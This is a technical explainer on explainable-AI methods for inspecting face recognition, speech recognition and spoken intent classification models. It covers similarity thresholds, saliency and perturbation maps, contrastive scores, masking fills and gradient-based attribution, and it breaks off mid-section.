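# Explainable AI methods for inspecting face recognition, speech recognition and intent classification models

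## How the models turn faces and speech into outputs

Explainable AI is a collection of methods for finding out why a trained model produced the output it did. The methods are well suited to face recognition networks, which score how alike two faces are; speech recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text; and intent classifiers, which sort a request such as "turn up the heat in the kitchen" into one of a fixed set of commands. All three are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, example by example until the outputs are mostly right. No programmer writes the resulting rule, so anyone who wants to know why a face was rejected or a word was transcribed wrongly has to work it out from the numbers in the network, and it helps to know what those numbers are.

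### From a photograph to a match

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a face recognition method that is easy to follow because its developers published the code, training data and trained networks. Software first aligns the face by finding five points on it (typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth) and using them to cut out an upright square of 112 by 112 pixels. A convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image in layer after layer, then converts the square into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Biometrics papers also call it a template.

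One embedding is useless alone. The system needs a second one, and it treats both lists as arrows in a 512-dimensional space and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity score = cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of arrow a. The score is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

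The 512 numbers get their usefulness from training. During training the network carries an extra last layer with one arrow for every person in the training set, some 85,000 people in one of the sets that Deng and colleagues used. The procedure penalises the network when a photograph's embedding lies too far from its own person's arrow compared with everybody else's. For a single photograph the penalty is

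L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

where θ_y is the angle to the correct person's arrow, the θ_j are the angles to the others, s is a fixed scale (64) and m is a handicap of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The handicap makes the right answer look worse than it is, so training has to pull one person's photographs into a tighter bundle than plain classification would need. Afterwards the developers throw the extra layer away. What remains can compare people who never appeared in the training set.

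Deng and colleagues measured these angles on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set. On average, an embedding lay 28 degrees from the centre of its own person's bundle, and that centre lay 67 degrees from the nearest other person's centre. The corresponding cosines are about 0.88 and 0.40, so a threshold can be set between them. The gap narrows when two photographs of a person differ in pose or age, because the angle between them grows. Training penalises the network only for wrong angles, so none of the 512 entries is assigned to a named feature such as eyes, nose or skin.

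Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, distinguish two uses of the score. Verification is a one-to-one comparison. At a passport gate, for example, the system embeds a traveller's live photograph (the query image) and passport photograph (the reference image), and declares a match if their score passes a threshold. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the system compares one query image with every reference image in a stored collection, called a gallery, and ranks the results.

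Someone has to choose the threshold. Raising it makes the system reject more people who are who they claim to be (false non-matches), and lowering it makes the system accept more strangers (false matches). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of these systems, reports in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that developers choose their own score scales, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000. A threshold from one product therefore can't be used in another, and according to NIST it often stops being valid when the product's version changes. Scores are also not probabilities, so a similarity of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the faces belong to the same person.

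How strict the threshold must be depends heavily on the task. NIST's one-to-one test had taken in more than 350 algorithms by March 2026, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives its default setting as one false match per million comparisons. That sounds severe. In a search through 12 million stored faces, though, it would turn up about a dozen strangers every time. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, do the sum for a gallery of that size: to hold false alarms to one search in 400, a single comparison may go wrong only about once in 5 billion. (Strictly, the sum applies only to algorithms that search by making 12 million separate comparisons, and some do not.)

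The top-ranked match can also fall below the threshold. Grother and colleagues report thousands of mugshot searches that ranked the right person first, but with a score that could fall below a working system's threshold. A detective who reads the whole list would find that person, but an automatic gate would report no match. When a system misses someone, the cause may therefore be the threshold and have little to do with which parts of the face the network used.

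A single threshold can also produce very different error rates for different groups of people. In one example from NIST, searches for East Asian women produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for eastern European women. The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave more chances for a wrong match, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap.

### From a recording to a transcript

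A computer receives sound as a series of air-pressure readings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, processes them. Whisper takes 30 seconds of audio at a time, at 16,000 readings per second, and converts it into a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each cell holds the energy in one frequency band during one 25-millisecond window. A new window starts every 10 milliseconds, so a 30-second segment yields 3,000 columns. The original models use 80 bands on the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. The large-v3 version uses 128, according to the model card for OpenAI's *Whisper*.

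The encoder's opening layers halve the number of time steps in this grid to 1,500, one for every 20 milliseconds. In the large models, 32 more layers then rewrite the list of numbers at each step using information from the other steps. The final numbers for a given moment therefore also contain information about the speech before and after it, which matters a lot when tracing a word back to a stretch of audio.

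The decoder writes the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. A few special tokens come first, to set the language and to choose between transcription and translation. At each later step, the decoder uses the encoder's output and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, it adds the most likely token to the text and repeats the process until it produces an end marker.

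Cross-attention connects the two halves. At each decoder layer the network turns the decoder's current state into a query vector and each of the encoder's 1,500 outputs into a key vector. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, write the resulting weights as

CA = softmax( Q Kᵀ / √d_k )

The rows of Q are the queries, the rows of K are the keys, and d_k is the length of one key. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Each token therefore gets a row of weights over the time steps, and the decoder uses them to take a weighted average of transformed copies of the encoder's outputs. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Whisper's large models have 32 decoder layers with 20 heads each, so every token gets 640 rows of 1,500 weights. Papi and colleagues found that cross-attention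 captures only about half of what matters in the input, so a row of weights is an incomplete guide to which audio a word came from.

The decoder builds on its own earlier text, so it is partly a language model, which predicts plausible next words. This can help with unclear audio, but OpenAI suspects it is also why Whisper sometimes outputs sentences that nobody spoke. Radford and colleagues list these invented sentences among the model's persistent errors, along with endless repetition and missing words at the start or end of a segment. Early versions also filled in speakers' names, nearly always wrongly, because so many transcripts in the training data contained them. The developers needed an extra round of training to stop this.

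Some speech recognisers have no cross-attention to inspect. One common design, connectionist temporal classification, assigns labels directly to the time steps of the encoded audio. Another gives a general language model the encoded audio as a prefix to the text. Qwen2-Audio, one of the two systems analysed in *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025), uses this second design.

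The usual measure of a transcript is word error rate. Count the smallest number of substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I) words that separate the output from the correct transcript, and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N). If someone says "turn up the heat in the kitchen" and the recogniser outputs "turn up heat in the chicken now", then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N = (1 + 1 + 1) / 7 ≈ 43%

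This measure is crude because it counts the lost "the" as heavily as the "chicken" error. It also treats "sixty-eight million dollars" and "$68 million" as different unless someone standardises both texts first. Radford and colleagues found that standardising cut the error rate by up to half on several datasets. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same weakness by comparing language-model measures of whether two transcripts mean the same thing.

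Word error rate is still the usual measure for comparing speech recognisers. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 of them on English recordings. As of March 2026, Whisper large-v3 was no longer the most accurate, averaging 7.44% against 5.42% for the best system. It is still sensible to study Whisper because about a third of the open models on the leaderboard use its encoder or architecture.

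### From a command to an intent

A voice-controlled heater needs an instruction it can carry out, rather than just a transcript. *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2019) introduced Fluent Speech Commands, a dataset of 30,043 recorded commands from 97 speakers that shows how engineers usually set up the problem. Each recording has slots for an action, an object and a location. Each slot takes one of a few fixed values, and the combination is the intent. "Turn up the heat in the kitchen" has the action "increase", the object "heat" and the location "kitchen", while "turn on the lights" has the location "none". The dataset covers 31 intents in 248 wordings, and a prediction counts as correct only if all three slots are right.

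Systems classify the intent of speech in two ways. In the conventional method, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and a text classifier then assigns an intent to the transcript. In the direct method, a single network maps the audio to an intent without producing any text.

Lugosch and colleagues built a network that predicts a command's intent directly from speech, without transcribing it first. They began by training the network on 960 hours of audiobooks to recognise phonemes (the individual sounds of speech) and the 10,000 most common words. They then replaced the phoneme and word outputs with a module that scores each possible slot value, keeping the layers underneath. This network got 98.8% of test commands right, compared with 96.6% for a network without the audiobook training. With only a tenth of the commands to learn from, the networks got 97.9% and 88.9% right, respectively.

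Faults are easier to locate in the conventional route because it produces a transcript before classifying the intent. If the transcript reads "chicken" instead of "kitchen", the recogniser made the error. If it correctly reads "kitchen" but the heat comes on in the bedroom, the likely source is the classifier or one of the further models that a full voice assistant adds. The direct route produces no transcript, though it can use tone of voice, which a transcript loses. It can also confuse words that sound alike. Lugosch and colleagues describe a network whose training commands mention "bedroom" and "washroom" but never "bathroom". Given a "bathroom" command, it outputs the bedroom intent. A text classifier can avoid this mistake if it represents words by embeddings that put similar meanings close together.

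### Why people call these models black boxes

The term "black box" covers two situations. In one, researchers cannot see inside the model. Developers submit their algorithms to NIST as compiled software, so Grother and colleagues can measure the errors but cannot describe how the algorithms work. Srivastav and colleagues likewise leave the encoders and decoders of commercial recognisers blank in their results.

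Other models have public weights, but being able to inspect them doesn't help much. OpenAI lets anyone download all 1.55 billion weights of Whisper large-v3. A person can use them to rerun the model and check every multiplication, but they come with no explanation of what each weight does.

Good test results do not always show which rule a network has learned. Lugosch and colleagues trained networks on just three phrases: "turn on the lights", "turn off the lights" and "switch on the lights". A network could fit these equally well by learning that "off" means off or that "switch" always means on. Only a new phrase can distinguish the two rules, so they added "switch off the lights" to the test set, where it made up most of the examples. The networks with audiobook training reached 97% accuracy, so they had evidently learned that "off" means off.

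### Four ways of looking for reasons

Perturbation methods change the input, for instance by swapping in a new phrase, masking a patch of a face or silencing a stretch of sound, and record how the output changes. Gradient methods work backwards through the network's calculations to estimate how strongly each pixel or spectrogram cell influences the output. Other methods examine internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as the speaker's accent, from those numbers alone. Researchers can also change the activations. Glazer and colleagues, for example, set some of Whisper's activations to zero, or replace them with activations from a run on white noise, and check whether the transcript changes.

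Perturbation only requires running the model again and seeing its score, so it works even when the model's internals are inaccessible. The other methods generally require access to those internals. A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it. Changing an activation tests whether the output depends on that activation.

All of these methods explain a model's output, which is only part of explaining an event in the world. Suppose a shop's camera system matches a customer to a stored photograph of a shoplifter, and a guard asks her to leave. NIST cites the real case of the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. A saliency map, which scores each part of an image by how much it mattered to the output, might show that the area around the customer's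 eyes pushed the similarity score over the threshold. The map could be correct even if she is not the person in the photograph. Grother and colleagues list twins and lookalikes among the sources of very high scores between different people, and a correct map of such a match would show real similarities. The map also wouldn't explain why the guard asked her to leave. An investigator would have to find out who set the threshold, how the photograph got into the collection, and what the shop had told its guards to do when the system reported a match.

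## Choosing what to explain and what to compare it with

Anyone making a saliency map has to choose which of the model's numbers to explain, which alternative to compare the output with ("why this person and not that one?"), and what to put in place of the parts of the input they remove. Different choices can produce very different maps of the same photograph or recording. These maps may all be correct, because they explain different things.

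### The score or the decision

Suppose a face recognition system with a threshold of 0.35 gives two photographs a similarity score of 0.41 and declares a match. Covering the nose lowers the score to 0.37, and covering the eyes lowers it to 0.33. Both regions help explain the score, with the eyes mattering twice as much as the nose. Only the eyes help explain the match, because the score stays above the threshold when the nose alone is covered.

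A traveller stuck at a passport gate presumably wants the decision explained. A developer may prefer an explanation of the score, which doesn't depend on the threshold. For example, at a threshold of 0.38, covering the nose would also overturn the match, even though the network is unchanged.

A third option is the margin, the score minus the threshold, which is 0.06 here. For masking it adds little, since subtracting the same constant from every score leaves the drops as they were. It matters more when a method splits the score among the entries of the embedding. Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*, scale both embeddings to length 1, so that the score s is the sum of the products a_n of matching entries. They then give each of the N entries an equal share of the threshold t:

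s − t = Σ (a_n − t/N)

An entry counts toward a match if its product is at least t/N, its equal share of the threshold, and against a match otherwise. With 512 entries and a threshold of 0.35, that share is about 0.0007, so an entry contributing 0.0005 raises the score but still counts against the match. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, subtract the same share in their method, FGGB.

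The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the network corresponds to it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, consider the threshold arbitrary and leave it out. They look for the pixels whose change would most lower the score s, and separately for those whose change would most raise it. Their maps explain the score, so they can't show by themselves which region determined a decision.

### A single number for a transcript or a command

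A transcript has no similarity score, and masking can change its length as well as its words. One solution is to explain a single token at a time, using its log-probability given the audio X and the earlier tokens:

log p(y_k | X, y_1, …, y_(k−1))

The investigator keeps the earlier tokens fixed while masking the audio. Otherwise, one early mistake could alter every token after it, and the investigator couldn't tell how much of the change belonged to the token being explained.

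Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, also fix the earlier tokens, but they measure how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) log [ P(v) / Q(v) ]

P(v) is the probability of token v with the original audio, and Q(v) is its probability with the masked audio. For example, a recogniser might give "rice" 0.6, "lice" 0.3 and "mice" 0.1 with the original audio, and 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35 with some of it masked. A map of the probability of "rice" would show no effect from the masking, because that probability hasn't changed. The divergence is about 0.41, because masking changed how likely the alternatives were.

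Fucci and colleagues tested this choice by deleting the audio that their maps ranked highest and tracking the rise in word error rate. Maps that used the divergence scored 92.54, against 87.44 for maps that used the drop in the token's own probability (higher is better). But the divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a stretch of audio supported "rice" or counted against it.

Explaining a whole word requires combining the probabilities of its tokens. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Unheard Alternative* that multiplying them isn't quite enough, because the tokens may only be the start of a longer word, as Italian "professore" is of "professoressa". They therefore include the probability that the word ends after those tokens.

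A cruder approach reduces the whole transcript to a yes-or-no label. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, mask parts of the audio and label the resulting transcript "correct" if it is close enough to the recogniser's transcript of the original audio. The original transcript may be wrong, but it is the output they want to explain. They then look for a small set of audio frames that is enough to keep the label "correct".

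The experiments used two definitions of a "close enough" transcript. The strict one requires a word error rate of zero. The loose one turns both transcripts into sentence embeddings, lists of numbers meant to capture meaning, and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between them. On 100 recordings, the strict rule produced larger explanations. One search method kept 92% of the frames on average under the strict rule, while another kept 56% under the loose one. Much of the larger figure comes from not allowing a single changed word, so it doesn't show that the recogniser used nearly all the audio. The loose rule could well treat "turn up the heat" and "turn down the heat" as equivalent, because the sentences are similar and the cutoff is only 0.5.

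Intent classifiers give each possible value a probability, but a Fluent Speech Commands intent has three slots (action, object and location), each with its own probabilities, so a word's importance can differ between slots. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, silence one word at a time and record how far the probability of the chosen value drops in each slot. In "Turn up the bedroom heat", silencing "heat" lowered the probability of the object "heat" by 0.550, the location "bedroom" by 0.323 and the action "increase" by only 0.021.

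The drop also doesn't show which actions gained the lost probability. If "increase" has a probability of 0.80 and the runner-up, "decrease", has 0.15, silencing one word might change them to 0.50 and 0.45. Silencing another might change them to 0.50 and 0.05, with the rest going to other actions. The probability of "increase" drops by 0.30 both times, but its lead over "decrease" falls from 0.65 to 0.05 in the first case and to 0.45 in the second. Only the first word was holding down the probability of turning the heater the wrong way.

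### Why this and not that

Measuring the lead over a runner-up is a simple form of contrastive explanation, which explains why the model produced one output rather than a particular other. Contrasts are useful in language because many factors affect the choice of a word. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a model that completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation usually attributes most of the prediction to the word just before it, here "from", which many other verbs could also follow.

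The same problem arises with "rice" and "lice". The vowel and the final consonant are evidence for both words, so an ordinary map of "rice" may highlight the whole word. Asking "why 'rice' and not 'lice'?" should narrow the map to the first consonant, but whether it does depends on the formula. The usual one, the difference score, takes the drop in the chosen word's probability and subtracts the drop in the alternative's. Conti and colleagues prefer a relative score:

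p(rice) / [p(rice) + p(lice)] before masking, minus the same fraction after masking

Some invented probabilities show the difference:

| Audio silenced | p(rice) | p(lice) | Drop in p(rice) | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| Vowel | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.445 | 0 |
| First consonant | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

Silencing the vowel halves the probabilities of both words, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, and the vowel's relative score is zero. The difference score still ranks the vowel first, because "lice" starts out so unlikely that changes in its probability barely affect the score.

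Conti and colleagues found this problem in practice when studying speech translation. English "I am curious" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but Italian requires "curioso" or "curiosa". In their English-to-French tests, maps from the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary maps, compared with 0.33 for maps from the relative score. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) later used the same method to look for the words and frequencies behind a model's choice of gender.

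Sometimes the input doesn't explain why a model chose one output over another. When Conti and colleagues removed the 5% of the audio that mattered most to a feminine form, the model switched to the masculine in over 70% of the cases where it still produced either form. Switches from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%, however much audio they removed. They suspect, but have not shown, that the masculine is the model's default. If so, the reason for a masculine form lies in the training data rather than in any part of the recording.

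### What counts as explaining a face match

Researchers disagree about how many photographs an explanation of a face match should involve. Some early work used one photograph and mapped the features that distinguished that face from other people's. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, object that a system compares two photographs, and the most important part of one face may not be where the two look alike. For example, a scarf might cover a man's unusual mouth in the other photograph.

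Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, use three photographs: the query image, a reference image of the same person and a reference image of somebody else. Their map marks the parts of the query image that make it more like the first reference and less like the second. They wanted a contrast because maps for a pair of photographs almost always highlight the eyes and nose, which doesn't tell an examiner much. The number they explain is a triplet loss:

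L = max(0, ‖q − m‖² − ‖q − n‖² + α)

Here q, m and n are the embeddings of the query, the same person and the other person, and α is a fixed margin. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos θ. So when the loss is above zero, it equals twice the gap between the two similarity scores (the wrong person's minus the right person's) plus α.

Lu and colleagues reject the triplet for verification because the decision involves no third person. They want the method to show which regions of the two faces are similar when the system reports a match, and which are dissimilar when it doesn't. Several earlier methods mapped only similar regions, so they could not explain why the system had rejected someone.

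Zhang and Günther doubt that dissimilar regions always make sense. Two strangers' faces differ all over, and it is hard to say which part should differ most. The idea works better when something obvious blocks part of the face. Lu and colleagues' method, CorrRISE, covers random patches of a face and correlates them with the score. It marked face masks as dissimilar regions.

For identification, Lu and colleagues ask for a separate map for each of the top few reference images (they use five), showing where that image resembles the query. Williford and colleagues ask why the system ranked the top candidate above the second. Their question seems the better fit because a ranking is a comparison. Five separate maps might all highlight the nose without showing why one candidate came first. However, the investigator has to choose which candidate to compare with the top one, and a different choice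 can give a different map.

### What to put in the gap

A face recognition network takes a full square of pixels as input, so removing a region such as the nose means replacing its pixels with something else. Black squares and noise add sharp edges that the network may treat as features, as Zhang and Günther point out, while blurring may not remove the information because modern networks work well on blurred images.

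Tests haven't shown that any one fill is best in general. Lu and colleagues originally multiplied the covered pixels by random values between 0 and 1, then tried several alternatives and settled on black. Williford and colleagues got better results from a blurred fill than from grey. The two groups compared different fills on different tests, so neither result shows which fill to use elsewhere.

The fill also affects what the comparison measures. A black patch shows what the score would be if something hid the nose, and a blurred patch shows what it would be without the nose's fine detail. Inpainting, which paints in a plausible new nose, shows what it would be if the person had a different nose. Williford and colleagues used inpainting to create their "somebody else", a copy of the person with only one region of the face changed.

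The effect of replacing part of an audio input with zeros depends on how the audio is represented. Pastor and colleagues write zeros into the sound wave, which produces silence. Fucci and colleagues write them into a normalised spectrogram, where zero is the recording's average energy. They chose this fill because their recogniser was trained on inputs with similar gaps.

In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested whether any audio fill is neutral by replacing whole clips with fills. Of three sound classifiers, two labelled the all-zero clips "silence" and one labelled them "music". The classifiers often labelled average-energy clips as mains hum or a sine wave, and random-noise clips as white noise or static. A map made with one of these fills therefore compares the original sound with silence, a hum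 or a hiss, not with the absence of sound information.

The choice of fill can change which parts of a recording look important. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, tried five fills on a network that detects singing. They divided each of eight excerpts into ten segments and listed the three most influential. The lists for different fills had little overlap. Filling with the average value worked best for locating influential moments in time, though they showed this only for that detector. It's sensible to repeat an explanation with at least two fills and to distrust any region that appears with only one. In speech, masking a stretch can also break the continuity of the sound, as *Listening with Attention* (2026) notes. Unnatural inputs like these can also make tests of an explanation give misleading results.

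### What the available access allows

Limited access to a model can rule out some of these choices.

| Access | What the investigator can measure | Usable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | Whether a masked input still gives the same match, transcript or intent | Searching for a small set of regions or audio frames that preserves or overturns the output, as Wu and colleagues do |
| Scores | How far a mask moves a similarity score or a probability | CorrRISE, the audio maps of SPES, silencing single words, contrastive scores |
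| Gradients | How sensitive the score is to each pixel or spectrogram cell | The methods of Huber and colleagues, FGGB, FAME |
| Full weights | Internal activations, and the effect of changing them | All of the above, plus linear probes, cross-attention and activation patching |

If the investigator could see only the decision, the mask that lowered the score from 0.41 to 0.37 would appear to have no effect. They would have to combine it with other masks to discover that it mattered. For speech, access to scores has to include the token probabilities, and SPES needs them for the whole vocabulary. A service that returns only text allows only what is listed in the first row.

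Methods with less access to the model usually need more computation. xFace, a score-based method for faces, runs the network 2,260 times for a single map, according to *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025). CorrRISE uses 1,000 masks by default, and Fucci and colleagues used 20,000 for the audio. Huber and colleagues worry that the resulting delays would be impractical for someone waiting for a system to respond. Gradient methods are generally faster, though FAME still takes 500 steps.

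The label "model-agnostic" does not reliably indicate what access a method needs. Galdi, Mirabet Herranz and colleagues (2023) use it in *Explainability Protocol and Methods (v2)* for methods that examine only inputs and outputs. Lu and colleagues apply it to FGGB because the method works on different face recognition networks. But FGGB needs gradients from the network it explains, so it would not work on the compiled software that developers send to NIST.

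## Finding which parts of a face drove a match or a rejection

Covering the eyes and measuring how much the similarity score changes tests only that region. Mapping the whole face requires testing every region and estimating how much each pixel contributed to each change in the score. Both perturbation and gradient methods can do this.

### Hiding patches at random

CorrRISE, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023, maps one photograph of the pair at a time:

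1. Place ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels at random on the 112-by-112 photograph. Together they have 72% of its area, but they overlap, so they hide roughly half of it.
2. Compute the similarity score between this masked photograph and the other one, which stays whole.
3. Repeat with fresh random masks, 500 times in the original version.
4. For each pixel, compute the correlation between the pixel's visibility and the score.
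5. Put the pixels with a positive correlation in a "similar" map and those with a negative one in a "dissimilar" map.

The procedure then runs again with the two photographs swapped. Masking both photographs at once would be quicker, but Lu and colleagues warn that it can lead a system to match two unrelated people.

The correlation in step 4 is Pearson's:

r = Σ_k (m_k − m̄)(s_k − s̄) / √[ Σ_k (m_k − m̄)² · Σ_k (s_k − s̄)² ]

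Here m_k is 1 if mask k leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, s_k is the score with that mask, and the bars mark averages over all the masks. Six invented masks are enough to see how it works:

| Mask | Score | Eye pixel | Ear pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | visible | visible |
| 2 | 0.58 | visible | hidden |
| 3 | 0.31 | hidden | visible |
| 4 | 0.35 | hidden | hidden |
| 5 | 0.60 | visible | visible |
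| 6 | 0.30 | hidden | hidden |

The score averages 0.60 when the eye pixel is visible and 0.32 when it is hidden, which gives r = 0.99. For the ear pixel the averages are 0.51 and 0.41, and r = 0.35.

The ear's r of 0.35 may be due to chance. Even for a pixel with no effect on the score, r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 1) for N masks, which is 0.45 for six masks. The eye's 0.99 could also be a coincidence. There are only 20 ways to leave a pixel visible in three masks out of six, so about one irrelevant pixel in 20 would share the eye's pattern. With 500 masks, the standard deviation falls to 0.045, and an r of 0.35 would be very hard to attribute to chance.

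CorrRISE does not correct for chance correlations when it splits the map. It counts any value above zero as similar and any value below zero as dissimilar. The same squares nearly always cover neighbouring pixels, so chance correlations form convincing blobs rather than specks. Running the method again with new masks is an easy way to find out which faint blobs are real.

The benefit of adding more masks levels off fairly soon. Researchers usually grade a map by its deletion and insertion scores. The deletion score is the system's average accuracy as they remove the top-ranked pixels, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average accuracy as they add those pixels to a blank image, so higher is better. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, Lu and colleagues improved the deletion score from 24.76 to 23.58 by increasing the number of masks from 100 to 500. Using 1,500 masks improved it only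 to 23.35.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If every score in the table were only a tenth as far from the average, both values of r would stay the same. A bright eye region therefore means that hiding the eyes reliably lowers the score, but the drop may be too small to overturn the match.

The maps are most interesting when the system gets something wrong. Lu and colleagues show two cases in which ArcFace matched a person with a lookalike. In both, the map marked the nose and mouth as similar and hardly anything as dissimilar. In a gallery search, the fourth and fifth candidates for one query image resembled it mainly in their glasses, which an examiner would presumably want to know. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) have models explain a comparison in words. They make the fair criticism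 that such maps show where a network found its evidence but not whether the evidence was any good.

### One patch at a time

An older and simpler approach slides a single patch across the face. Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, move a square across the photograph five pixels at a time and record the distance d = 1 − cos θ between the two embeddings. Their method, xFace, gives each pixel the value

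S = (1/N) Σ_i (d_i − d₀) M_i

where d₀ is the distance without a patch, d_i is the distance with patch i in place, and M_i is 1 for the pixels under that patch and 0 elsewhere. A positive value means that covering the pixel pushed the faces apart, so xFace marks it as similar. The method repeats this for squares of 7, 14 and 28 pixels and averages the maps, after dividing each by the area of its square. The size matters a lot, because the smallest square picks out details that disappear with the largest. Grey, white and noisy squares gave nearly the same maps, while black gave the weakest.

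Covering one part of a face at a time can miss important regions, because different parts of a face carry much of the same information. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* describes networks that were each trained on just one patch of the face. The network trained on only the central 56 by 56 pixels, a quarter of the photograph, averaged 94.4% accuracy over seven test sets, against 95.1% for a network trained on the whole photograph. These are separate networks, so the results show how much information a patch holds, not what a full-face network uses. But if a full-face network can recognise someone from either eye, covering just one eye has little effect, and a map made by covering single patches marks both eyes as unimportant. CorrRISE suffers less from this because it hides about half of the photograph at once, often including both eyes. Its map still can't show that the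 network could use either eye in place of the other.

### Following the score back to the last grid

One backward pass through the network gives a gradient for every number in it, which is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a method from 2016 for image classifiers, uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. In the face networks discussed here this layer is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell holds a few hundred numbers, called channels. With A_ijk for channel k in cell (i, j) and s for the similarity score, the map is

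w_k = (1/49) Σ_(i,j) ∂s/∂A_ijk

G_ij = Σ_k w_k A_ijk

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the grid and uses the average as the channel's weight in every cell. Software then stretches the grid's 49 values over the photograph, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

The averaging makes sense for a classifier that itself averages the grid before deciding, but most face networks flatten the grid into one long list and give every channel in every cell its own weight. Suppose a channel raises the score when active in the nose cell and lowers it equally when active in the chin cell. Its gradients there are +1 and −1, which average to zero, so the channel disappears from the map even though it affected the score in both places.

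*Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2019) fixes this by skipping the averaging and multiplying each number by its own gradient, A_ijk · ∂s/∂A_ijk. If the network flattens its grid and the gradient is taken before the division by the embeddings' lengths, this gives each cell's actual contribution to the score. Including the division in the gradient plays down the strongest channels and scatters the map.

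They tested this on photographs of birds by checking whether the highlighted area fell on the bird. It did in 16.7% of the photographs with plain Grad-CAM, 48.3% when they took the gradient before the division, and 50.6% with their full decomposition. A map can land on the bird without showing what the network used, so these figures are only weak support, though the first increase is large. *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning* (2025) reports that a relative of Grad-CAM built on the gradient of cosine similarity still often highlights irrelevant background.

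The decomposition can also split the score between pairs of cells, one from each photograph:

contribution of cells p and q = (W_p A_p) · (W_q A_q) / Z

A_p is the list of numbers in cell p of the first photograph, A_q is the same for cell q of the second, W_p and W_q are the final layer's weights for those cells, and Z is the product of the embeddings' lengths. The contributions add up to the score, apart from some terms from constants in the final layer. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the ordinary map of a face highlighted only the eyes, but the pairwise map showed a strong link between its mouth and the mouth in the other photograph, which two ordinary maps side by side can't reveal.

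### What a cell in the grid has seen

All of these grid-based maps rely on the assumption that a cell's activations reflect the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther tested this in 2026 by applying FAME to single cells instead of the score. They picked a cell, changed the photograph step by step to push all of that cell's activations towards zero, and looked at which pixels had changed.

In a shallow face network, each cell of the grid drew on its own fairly fixed area. In networks of 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row drew on the middle of the face. A Grad-CAM map that highlights the forehead may therefore be showing evidence from the nose or eyes, which the software misplaced when it stretched the grid over the photograph.

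The evidence is visual, and the main example for faces is a single profile photograph, which is too little to estimate a typical size for the shift. A shift is possible, though, because each layer of these networks mixes neighbouring positions, and after a hundred layers a cell can draw on most of the photograph.

### Going all the way back to the pixels

Computing the gradient all the way back to the photograph avoids the stretching. The first such methods for faces differ mainly in how they combine the embedding's entries. As before, a_n is the product of the nth entries of the two embeddings, and t/N is each entry's share of the threshold.

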